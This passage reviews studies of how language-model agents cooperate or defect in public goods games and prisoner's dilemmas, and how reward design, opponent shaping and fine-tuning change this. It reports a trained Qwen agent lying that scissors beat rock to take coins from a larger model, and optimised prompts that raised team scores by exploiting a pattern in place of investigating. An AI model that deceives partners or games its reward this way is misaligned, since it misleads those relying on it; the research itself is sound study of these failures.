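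If all seven agents join the same institution, each contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to the agent who contributed it. An agent ends the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. Punishing a free-rider poses a second dilemma, because the punisher bears the cost while the whole group benefits if the free-rider then contributes more. The prompts described the rules and the past rounds without suggesting a goal.

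| Model | Type | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctioning institution (%) | Contributed 5 or fewer (%) | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
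| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9 | 7.2 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 28.0 | 69.3 | 39.8 |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model, and Llama-3.3-70B slightly exceeded the 18.3 tokens that people contributed in the 2006 experiment. All the models used rewards more often than punishment, whereas people mostly used punishment.

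The researchers describe four patterns over time. All four ordinary models became more cooperative. The o1-mini agents left the sanctioning institution, and their contributions fell to zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened. Both o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between contributing and free-riding. The budget allowed only one run of each, so these swings may not be typical.

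The three o3-mini rows fit the paper's thesis less well. They come from one model with different amounts of reasoning. With more reasoning, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but its earnings fell. Without punishment, a group earns 40 tokens per agent plus 0.6 for each token contributed, which would be 47.5 per agent at high reasoning effort. The agents earned 37.0, so punishment reduced earnings by more than 10 tokens per agent per round.

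Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the reasons the agents gave. The increasingly cooperative agents used cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than the increasingly defecting ones. The defecting agents more often cited free-riding or the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. The comparison is between four models and one, since only o1-mini showed the defecting pattern. A model's stated reasons can also omit the real cause of its choice. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), one model treated a video games company differently than other models did, but its reasoning text did not clearly connect this treatment to the relevant fact about the company.

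### Did training on correct answers cause the difference?

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found a similar gap in simpler, single-round games. In their public goods game, four players each start with 100 points and give all or nothing to a pot that is doubled and split equally, so a player who gives ends up with 50 points fewer than if they had kept their points. They tested four pairs of models, each pair from one developer, 100 times per game.

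| Pair (ordinary / reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

*Cooperative choices out of 100.*

They then mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more by free-riding on GPT-4o, but GPT-4o gave less over time. Groups with more o1 players earned less overall. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups averaged 740. These figures appear to be each group's total gain from contributing, which would be 4,000 points if everyone always contributed.

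Reasoning models were less cooperative in both studies, but reinforcement learning may not be the cause. Besides being rewarded for correct answers in training, a reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often differs from an ordinary model in data, size and instruction tuning. Li and Shirado assume that the models they paired share training data and algorithms because they were released at about the same time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not pair their models, and every reasoning model they tested came from OpenAI.

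One of Li and Shirado's experiments separates deliberation from training by prompting the same GPT-4o to reason in a set number of steps before choosing. Contributions fell from 96 per cent with one step to 33 per cent with 15, and asking the model to reflect on its first answer cut them by 58 per cent. No weights changed, so deliberation can lower cooperation without further training, although the instructions may also have contributed. GPT-4o planned its own steps, and in one published example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". Asking the model to consider the outcomes and answer again could also have implied that its first answer was wrong.

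Turning reasoning on and off within one model has had much smaller effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 4 and 6 points in the table above. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 38 games with 25 models and measured a cooperation rate of 28.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking and 26.5 per cent with it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was half a point. These comparisons hold training fixed, so they can't detect a change that training made to both modes.

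In Affonso's data, a model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its reasoning ability, size or generation did. Rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Google's models rose from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 15.1 per cent with GPT-4.1 Nano and 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated at 48.4 per cent. The rates are not fully comparable, because the nine largest models played only scripted opponents, with one trial per setting, while the others also played each other.

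None of these studies isolated the effect of training by giving the same games to a model and to a copy of it trained only on correct answers. The formula for penalised training does not predict an effect on the games, because a reward that applies only to mathematics prompts leaves the best policy on all other prompts equal to the prior. Any effect on a public goods game would have to come through weights that the two tasks share.

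Reasoning may make a model's choices follow the payoffs more closely, whether those favor cooperation or defection. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, in a harmony game, where a player earns more by cooperating whatever the other does. All three cooperated every time, unlike the non-reasoning models, though each condition had only one run per model. In the main game, the reasoning models tended to respond more strongly to their partner's strategy than the non-reasoning models did.

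This explanation doesn't cover every case. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks in which an agent loses nothing by helping, and some models still withheld help. In their private reasoning, these models treated information as something to trade, even though sharing it freely was the best strategy. Switching off written reasoning doesn't guarantee cooperation. When Liu and colleagues did so, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation in the public goods game still fell from 100 per cent when it was given no record of past rounds to 70 per cent when it was given a record of 80.

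### Rewarding each player's own points

The effect of training is much easier to isolate when researchers do the training themselves. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) rewarded each model with its own points in three two-player games of ten rounds each. In their iterated (repeated) prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The prompt labels the moves A and B and doesn't name the game.

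In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. An item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, depending on its category, and both players can see all the values. Without communicating, each player claims some number of each item, and if the claims exceed the supply, the players split the supply in proportion to their claims.

In the third game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins and can send each other messages. Each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other, so they have to talk to find out who values the coins more. If the player with the winning hand always takes all ten, each player averages 50 points over many rounds. If the player with the losing hand also claims all ten, each gets five, so that player gains 5 points and the partner loses 50. If both always claim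 all ten, the average falls to 27.5.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters using a multi-agent form of GRPO. This method runs a group of games from the same random seed, so that the hands or item values match, and subtracts the average return of the other games from each game's return. Unlike standard GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation.

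In every game, every model ended at or near the payoff players get when both are greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models' average scores started higher and gradually fell. In the splitting games, the Qwen models' scores rose briefly and then fell sharply. The Trust-and-Split agents learned to tell the truth about their hands but still claim all the coins.

The training setup did almost nothing to preserve cooperative priors. The KL penalty was zero in the prisoner's dilemma, and in the splitting games its coefficient was 0.001, with points divided by 100. A gain of 5 points therefore became a reward of 0.05, which is 50 times the coefficient. Under the idealised formula, that is enough to multiply the odds of taking the gain by more than a billion billion. The experiments show that these priors don't survive such training by themselves, but not how much of them a stronger penalty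 would preserve.

Training for points also produced deception. The researchers trained a Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the agent began to exploit the larger model. In some games the agent had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, but the agent claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed. The lie earned points, and the reward had no term for honesty. A similar run against GPT-5 Nano had the same outcome, though with only one seed.

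### Why separate learners drift to defection

Suppose both players in this prisoner's dilemma cooperate with the same probability and neither reacts to the other's moves.

| Probability that each cooperates | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |

Defecting has a positive advantage in every row, so each update makes both players more likely to defect. Their average payoff falls, but they keep moving toward defection because each would still earn more by defecting in the next row. Learning stops only when both always defect and earn 1 point each.

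Retaliation can prevent this, because the return includes later rounds. Suppose the partner always answers cooperation with cooperation. Defecting once gains 2 points immediately, but if the partner retaliates in the next round, the defector loses 3 points, or 2.7 with the discount factor of 0.9 that Piche and colleagues used. Defecting once therefore increases the return unless the partner retaliates at least 74 per cent of the time. A model that is merely friendly will usually retaliate less often than that, so a friendly prior gives it little protection against a partner that learns.

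A learner's defections also hurt it later, because they change the games the other player learns from and so make that player defect more after the next update. The advantage calculation omits this loss because it treats the other player's policy as fixed. This was true even in these experiments, where one set of weights controlled both players, because the update for each player still treated the other's behaviour as part of the environment.

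### Rewarding the sum of payoffs

Piche and colleagues tried an obvious remedy in Trust-and-Split, which was to reward each agent with the total of both players' points. These agents earned 49.9 points with each other, almost the maximum of 50. Against greedy agents trained only on their own points, they earned 17.5 while the greedy agents earned 50.6. They would have averaged about 27.5 if they had claimed everything, as the greedy agents did.

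The prisoner's dilemma payoffs explain why such agents don't defend themselves. Two cooperators earn 6 points in total, a cooperator and a defector earn 5, and two defectors earn 2. Cooperating therefore adds 3 points to the total against a defector but only 1 against a cooperator, so an agent rewarded with the total does best by cooperating whatever the other player does. Retaliation lowers the total in the current round. It could raise the total later by discouraging a greedy partner, but these agents trained with partners that had the same reward, so they had little opportunity to learn that.

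### Advantage Alignment

In opponent shaping methods, an agent accounts for how its actions will change the other player's behaviour. LOLA, an early version from 2018, simulates the other player's next learning step and calculates how the agent's own policy would affect it. Piche and colleagues rejected LOLA for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters.

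Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues introduced for small networks, avoids the simulated step. It assumes that the other player tries to maximise its own return and that it chooses actions more often the more valuable they are to it. Under these assumptions, an agent can influence the other player by changing what each action is worth. If cooperating with the agent leads to good treatment later, cooperation becomes more valuable to the other player, which will then choose it more often. Working this through the policy gradient adds one term to the agent's advantage:

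adjusted advantage = own advantage now + λ × γ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (other player's advantage now)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets the strength of the new term. Both papers write λ as β, but it is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty. The sign of the new term depends on how the game has gone for the agent and on whether its current action helps the other player.

| The game so far, for the agent | Action that helps the other player | Action that hurts the other player |
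|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
| Worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

For example, suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for the other player, with λ at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. If the agent's past advantages sum to +2, the new term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 3 = 2.7, and the adjusted advantage of +1.7 makes cooperation more likely. If they sum to −2, the adjusted advantage is −3.7 and cooperation becomes less likely. The agent learns to cooperate when treated well and retaliate when treated badly, although nobody programmed either response. In Duque and colleagues' experiments, small networks trained this way played the prisoner's dilemma much like tit-for-tat.

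Duque and colleagues also prove that the new term vanishes when the players are at a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is such an equilibrium, so the method can steer learners away from it but can't move a pair that has already reached it. The agent needs to know the other player's advantages during training, but not when it plays afterwards.

To use the method with a language model, Piche and colleagues added the shared-seed groups described above and drew about half of the training opponents from older versions of the agent. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with eight random seeds per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with a player that always cooperated. Against a player that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too. The results in the splitting games were less clear.

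| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent / cooperator | 134 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent / greedy agent | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

*Average points per round. The cooperators in Trust-and-Split are the agents trained on the sum of payoffs.*

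Greedy agents gained only a few points from the trained agents. When the researchers trained a new agent for its own points against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most points. By contrast, the same kind of learner had deceived GPT-OSS-120B. Prompting the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the splitting games.

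In each splitting game, two of the eight seeds ended up greedy, which is not apparent from the averages. If those two earned the greedy payoff in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46 of the possible 50 points. Every run became greedy without the new term, but the method also depended on the other changes. Without older opponents, agents became greedy in Split No-Comm, and without the shared-seed groups they hardly learned in Trust-and-Split. When Olmo3 7B Instruct was trained with the settings chosen for Qwen, all three runs broke down into malformed text. If λ is too large, an agent can also increase the new term by doing badly itself. The evidence for the method so far comes from one model family and two-player games.

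### Shared rewards and individual effort

If a company deploys several agents on one task and rewards the team's result, an agent can free-ride on its teammates' effort. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests this with a game based on Bengt Holmström's 1982 theory of teams, in which nobody can observe how hard each member works. Each agent must choose an option in its own case, and one option is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which, by giving up a small task of its own and paying a fee, and it can then post a warning. The team succeeds only if everyone chooses correctly.

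In a simplified version with scripted partners, the small task is worth 0.35 points and team success is worth 1 point in total. An agent that investigates gives up 0.35 plus the fee and receives its share of the 1 point. With a fee of 0.10, it gives up 0.45, which an equal share of 0.50 covers. With a fee of 0.20, it gives up 0.55, so an agent with an equal share loses by investigating, although the team would still gain. Holmström showed that if the shares must add up to the whole, generally no way of dividing the result gives every member enough reason to make the effort. Training rewards don't have to add up to the whole, since a programmer can credit the full team total to every agent. That would remove the reason to shirk, but it can also leave agents defenceless against outsiders, as happened with those trained on summed payoffs.

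Malenfant varied the fee and the share over 3,015 decisions for each of five recent models, without training them on the game. All five answered questions about the payoffs almost perfectly, but as in the collective-risk game, correct answers did not guarantee matching choices. GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra investigated when it was profitable and mostly stopped when it wasn't. Claude Opus 4.8 changed its behaviour near the same point, but still investigated in 46 per cent of the decisions where doing so left it worse off. Fable 5 investigated in 98 per cent of such decisions, and in its written reasons it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to the other agent's safety.

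Rewarding team success can also produce success without investigation. Malenfant used an automatic method, GEPA, to rewrite the models' prompts to raise the game score. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while its rate of investigating fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. In the training games, the most attractive option was always the unsafe one, and the new prompts relied on this pattern. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed the pattern, and to zero when he reversed it.

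His alternative, CREDIT, trains on sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearance can solve them all. It credits an investigation only if replaying the game without that investigation gives a worse score in every version. With the resulting prompts, Muse investigated every time and succeeded in all three conditions. A designer who wants to encourage effort therefore has to measure how much it improves the result and reward that improvement.

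### Cooperation that pays and cooperation from a moral standard

An agent that cooperates to raise its own payoff and one that follows a moral standard can make the same moves until cooperation stops benefiting the player, as in the last round of a game with a known length. In Affonso's repeated games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and never in the tenth and last. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that it may not reason backwards from the end of the game. Claude rarely cooperated after an opponent had defected (under 5 per cent of rounds), so its behaviour is closer to reciprocity than to unconditional kindness.

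When the Advantage Alignment agents played Split No-Comm with cooperators, who never retaliate, they took 134 points and left their partners 102.7, although any ordinary view of fairness would give both an equal claim. Their training had taught them to cooperate with players who could punish defection. A fixed willingness to sacrifice is also hard to establish. Fable 5 almost always paid to protect its partner in the simplified team game, but in the full game it investigated in 56 per cent of cases when there was no fee and never at the highest fee.

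Own-payoff training can therefore produce reliable cooperation among agents that meet repeatedly and can punish each other, but it gives them no reason to cooperate with someone who is weak, absent or about to leave. In the final round of Trust-and-Split, a player with the losing hand gains 5 points by claiming all the coins, and its partner loses 50. A reward based only on the player's own points favours the claim. Giving the partner's points more than a tenth of the weight of the player's own would favour leaving the coins, but the designer would have to decide that the partner's loss matters, and then decide whether it still matters when the partner has cheated.

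## Can hand-written moral rewards teach a language model to cooperate?

A designer who has decided that a partner's losses matter can write that decision directly into the reward. Tennant and colleagues did this with Gemma2-2b-it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Developers more often take a model's values from human preference data, where people compare pairs of outputs and training favours the kind they prefer. The resulting values are spread over so many comparisons that nobody can inspect them directly. If a formula subtracts 3 points for a particular act, people can see what is being penalised and object to it.

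The same researchers had earlier used rewards of this kind to train agents without language in social dilemmas. A language model already has habits learned from text, which can strengthen or weaken the reward's effect. These habits can also lead the model to make the rewarded moves for reasons that have little to do with the intended value.

In each round, the prompt gave the payoffs and both players' previous moves, and the model had to answer with one of the two neutral action names. It received a penalty for any other answer. In the main runs, the model played against a tit-for-tat program.

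### The rewards, worked out

Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards. The first was the model's own points. The second was the sum of both players' points. This utilitarian reward is named after the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everybody. The third took away 3 points if the model defected against a player who had just cooperated, and was zero otherwise. This deontological reward is named after the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. The fourth added the same penalty to the model's own points.

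| Model's move / opponent's move | Own points | Utilitarian | Deontological | Own points + deontological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperate / defect | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect / cooperate | 4 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Defect / defect | 1 | 2 | −3 | −2 |

*The two right-hand columns apply when the opponent cooperated in the previous round. If the opponent defected, the deontological reward is zero in every row and the combined reward equals the model's own points.*

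Under these payoffs, cooperating lowers the model's payoff by 1 point and raises the opponent's by 3, whatever the opponent does. The utilitarian reward adds the two payoffs together, so cooperating always raises it by 2, from 4 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 4 against a defector. Unconditional cooperation is therefore the best policy under this reward, as it was for the agents that Piche and colleagues trained on summed payoffs.

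The deontological reward discourages only defecting after the opponent has cooperated, which earns 3 points less than cooperating. If the opponent has defected, both moves earn zero. Under the formula for penalised training, a reward difference of zero leaves the prior odds unchanged, so in those rounds an ideally trained model would behave as it did before training.

Under the combined reward, the model's best reply in each single round is to copy the opponent's last move, which is tit-for-tat. If the opponent has just cooperated, defecting gains 1 point but brings a 3-point penalty, so the model does better by cooperating. If the opponent has just defected, no penalty applies and defecting is better by 1 point. Any penalty larger than 1 point would lead to the same best reply.

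### What training produced

Gemma learned to defect when its reward was its own points. It learned to cooperate under the utilitarian reward, and both players reached mutual cooperation. The deontological reward taught it to almost never defect against a cooperator, but it also cooperated more in general, which the reward did not require. Always cooperating breaks no rule, and it may be easier to learn than a policy that depends on the opponent's last move.

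The combined reward led to about equal shares of cooperation and defection, although the model again learned to avoid the forbidden act. Copying the opponent's last move would produce this even split, so it need not mean that the model learned nothing. Suppose both players copy each other's last move, and each of the four possible records of the previous round is equally likely at the start. If both players had made the same move, they keep making it. If only one had defected, they take turns defecting, and the model earns 0 in one round and 4 in the next, an average of 2 compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Averaged over all four starting records, the model cooperates half of the time.

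This result is better evidence that the model was using the record than the higher cooperation rates are, because a model can satisfy the utilitarian and deontological rewards by always giving the same answer, but it can't satisfy this reward that way. The result also shows a drawback of adding a duty to self-interest without an incentive to restore cooperation. If both players start by defecting, they never stop, because neither has a duty to cooperate first.

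### How far ahead did the selfish model look?

A selfish player with some patience should cooperate with tit-for-tat. Cooperating loses the player 1 point now but gains 3 points in the next round, when the opponent cooperates in return. If the player values next round's points at a fraction d of this round's, called the discount factor, cooperating is worthwhile when 3d is at least 1, or d is at least 1/3.

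Adding up the payoffs over a whole game gives the same threshold. Permanent cooperation earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3 ÷ (1 − d) in a game without a fixed end. Permanent defection against an opponent who starts out cooperating earns 4 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + d ÷ (1 − d). The two totals are equal at d = 1/3, where both are 4.5. At d = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 13.

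So a learner that defects here either places little value on future rewards or never received credit for them. Tennant and colleagues state no discount across rounds, and they kept the default PPO settings of TRL, a training library. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the PPO trainer needs a reward at each step. Another library, verl, whose code for computing advantages derives from TRL's, assigns rewards to the tokens of a single response and discounts from token to token within it. If TRL works the same way, a short answer such as an action name would receive credit only for the points from its own round. Unless the researchers wrote extra code to link the rounds, the reward for cooperating never included the 3 points that came back a round later.

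On that reading, which the library's design supports but does not prove, Gemma learned the better reply to a single round and applied it repeatedly. Exploiting tit-for-tat in this way is unprofitable over a long game, and Gemma gave up about 2 points per round by doing it. Piche and colleagues did include later rounds in the returns, and found that a learner rewarded with its own points came to cooperate with a fixed partner that punished greed.

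This limitation does not undermine the moral results, because both moral rewards favour the intended moves within a single round. But it weakens the comparison with the short-sighted selfish baseline, because a selfish model that planned ahead could also have had a reason to cooperate. To isolate the effect of the moral reward, an experimenter would need a selfish model that has learned to plan, and an opponent against whom planning gives no reason to cooperate, such as one that always cooperates or one the model will never meet again.

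### Unlearning selfish play

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether moral training could reverse a habit of defection. They rewarded the model with its own points for the first 500 episodes, then switched to one of the moral rewards for the remaining 500. The model cooperated much more after the switch. At the end of training it still cooperated less than models that had received the moral reward throughout, but in later tests the two kinds of model behaved similarly.

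This is unsurprising because, under the formula for penalised training, the final policy depends on the reference policy and the current reward, not on the order of earlier rewards. If the reference stays the same, a model previously trained to be selfish should end up with the same policy as one that wasn't, given enough time. The earlier training can still slow learning, because the selfish model seldom samples the cooperative move.

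If 500 episodes of moral reward can undo a selfish habit, a similar amount of training that rewards the model for its own points could undo a moral one. "Unlearning" may also be too strong a word, because the model's moves don't show whether the old habit was erased or only covered by a newer one. The experiment is still useful to a developer who inherits a model trained to maximize its own points, since it suggests that the developer doesn't have to start again from the original weights.

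### Transfer to other games

A value should carry over to new situations where it applies, so Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models in four games not used in training. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and cooperating is best if the other cooperates too. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, but both suffer most if neither does. In Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to attend the same concert but disagree about which one. In Defective Coordination, the players earn most if both choose the action that stands in the place of defection.

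The researchers measured how far a model's moral reward fell short of the best it could have earned in each game. Some learned policies carried over well to several games. The utilitarian model failed in Defective Coordination, where it kept cooperating even though cooperation no longer produced the largest total payoff.

This happens because, in the prisoner's dilemma used for training, "choose whatever raises the total" and "cooperate" lead to the same move after every possible record of earlier moves, so the reward could not favour either rule. Suppose that in Defective Coordination two defectors earn 4 points each, two cooperators earn 1 each, and players who choose differently earn nothing. Against an opponent who picks at random, cooperating earns the pair a total of 1 point on average, and defecting earns 4. A model trying to raise the total would therefore defect, while a model with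 a habit of cooperating would keep cooperating and lose three quarters of the points the pair could have earned.

The choice of opponent matters in this test too. After both players cooperate, a model facing tit-for-tat can reach the better outcome, mutual defection, only by first defecting alone, which leaves both with nothing for one round. A player who counts only the current round's total would keep cooperating, since 2 points beat none. A model trained with one-round credit could therefore cooperate in this game even if it cares about the total. Rounds in which the opponent is about to defect distinguish the explanations better, because even a short-sighted utilitarian would defect in those rounds.

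Transferring the deontological policy to other games raises a separate problem, because its rule refers to "defecting", and the harm this does depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gains 1 point and the other player loses 3. In Defective Coordination, the action in the same position harms nobody if both players choose it. A model that still avoids this action is following the rule where the reason for it no longer applies, but a score based on that rule will count this as a moral success.

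### A value or an association with a name?

The models may simply have learned to print a particular name rather than to cooperate. One of the two neutral names stood for cooperation throughout a training run, so a model could earn the utilitarian reward by learning to print that name. Tennant and colleagues tested for this in an appendix by swapping the meanings of the names after training. A model that had learned to cooperate should then have switched names and kept behaving the same way. Instead, the models' behavior changed, so part of what they had learned was tied to the names themselves.

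The tests fit together if we write down what each kind of learning predicts.

| What the model might have learned | Prisoner's dilemma | Same game, names exchanged | Defective Coordination, opponent about to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| To print a certain name | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| To pick the cooperative action | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| To raise the total | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

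*Predictions for a model trained with the utilitarian reward, if the name that stood for cooperation in training also does so in the right-hand column.*

Most of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where good results are consistent with every row. The exchange of names counts against either of the two lower rows as a complete account, and Defective Coordination counts against the bottom one. The combined reward seems to have produced copying, which requires at least some use of the record. But real models can be mixtures, and one could both read the record and lean towards a familiar name.

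If a test used the new names "action3" for cooperation and "action4" for defection, a model that had learned to prefer the lower number would still pass. A more thorough remedy would be to swap the names' meanings at random between training episodes, so that no name predicts the reward. Malenfant's CREDIT method uses the same idea. Similarly, adding Defective Coordination to the training games would make "cooperate" and "raise the total" earn different rewards.

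The moral reward may still describe a value well. The utilitarian formula is right in Defective Coordination, where it would have rewarded mutual defection. But the reward reaches the model only as numbers attached to its moves, and any rule that would have earned the same numbers fits the training equally well. A written reward is attractive because people can read what it values, but they can't read the trained policy in the same way.

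### Teaching by worked example

A developer can also skip the reward and show the model what an agent with a given set of values would do. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on worked solutions to prisoner's dilemmas. In this method, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers and is not rewarded for its own attempts.

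The solutions came from a utility function, a formula that scores each option by how much an agent values it:

utility = (1 − k) × own payoff, given what the other player is expected to do + k × own payoff if the other player acted in the same way

The number k, between 0 and 1, is the weight on what economists call a Kantian concern. The name comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Lu and colleagues built a "rational" agent with k = 0 and a "moral" agent with k = 0.5.

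With the payoffs that Tennant and colleagues used, cooperating is the better choice once k exceeds 1/3, whatever the other player does. Against a player who cooperates, cooperating is worth 3, because the payoff is the same in both parts of the formula, and defecting is worth 4(1 − k) + k, or 4 − 3k. Against a player who defects, cooperating is worth 3k and defecting is worth 1. The threshold equals the discount factor above because, in both cases, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. A patient player facing tit-for-tat gets the 3 back in the next round, multiplied by d, while a Kantian player imagines that the other player acts the same way and so counts the 3 with weight k.

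Lu and colleagues used a sequential version of the game, in which one player moves and the other sees that move before responding. A complete strategy then specifies what to do when moving first, how to respond to cooperation, and how to respond to defection. The Kantian term doesn't penalize retaliation in this version, because two players who both start by cooperating, return cooperation and punish defection never punish each other. As a result, an agent with k = 0.5 that would cooperate with a known defector in the one-shot game defects in the sequential game.

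Each agent learned from 400 examples. To make each example, the researchers drew four payoffs between 0 and 100, assumed that the other player cooperates about as often as people did in an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger, and calculated the best strategy. The example included both the calculation and the answer. For 80 per cent of the examples, they kept only payoffs for which the target agent's best strategy differed from that of other types, such as a pure altruist or someone who dislikes inequality. They then tested the agents on prisoner's dilemmas and two other games. In the trust game, one player can invest money, which grows, and the other can return part of it or keep everything. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and if the other refuses, both get very little.

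| Choice | People | GPT-4o before | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates when moving first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: answers cooperation with cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: answers defection with cooperation | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Trust game: invests | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Trust game: returns money | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
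| Ultimatum game: proposes an equal split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

*Percentage of choices, averaged over six sets of payoffs per game.*

The rational agent's response to cooperation changed most clearly. After a few hundred examples, it went from almost always cooperating to never cooperating. Describing the agent as self-interested in the prompt had not produced this change. GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates whether the prompt described the agent as rational or moral.

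The rational agent's other results fit its utility function less well. It cooperated every time it moved first, often against its own interest. One example is the prisoner's dilemma that paid 90 to a lone defector, 45 each for mutual cooperation, 15 each for mutual defection and 10 to a lone cooperator. Under the beliefs used in training, cooperating first had an expected value of 19.8 in that game, and defecting first 23.3. Lu and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to cooperate first because their selection of examples favoured payoffs for which that was the best response. In the trust game, the agent returned money 55 per cent of the time, although a purely selfish player in that position would keep everything. In the ultimatum game, when the least generous offer would have given it 15 points, it refused every time and got 10.

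The moral agent is harder to assess because GPT-4o already behaved much as the agent was supposed to. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's choices differ from the original model's mainly when the payoffs are 90, 45, 15 and 10, where it answered cooperation with cooperation in only 32 per cent of cases. The utility function explains this. When one player defects on the other, the two earn 50 points on average, more than the 45 each earns when both cooperate, and each player is equally likely to move first or second. Before players know their role, they can therefore all expect to do better under a rule of cooperating when moving first and defecting when moving second. The agent had apparently learned something other than a fixed habit of cooperating.

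But with 55 points for mutual cooperation and 20 for mutual defection, and the other two payoffs unchanged, the agent cooperated in every case. Under the formula, with the beliefs used in training, defecting on a cooperator is better by about 0.4 points. With the far more optimistic beliefs that the agent reported (that about 90 per cent of others would cooperate first), the advantage grows to more than 5 points. The agent's behaviour in the ultimatum game is further from the theory. According to the researchers, a Kantian player proposes the unequal split and accepts any offer, but the moral agent always proposed an equal split and accepted only 2 per cent of the least generous offers.

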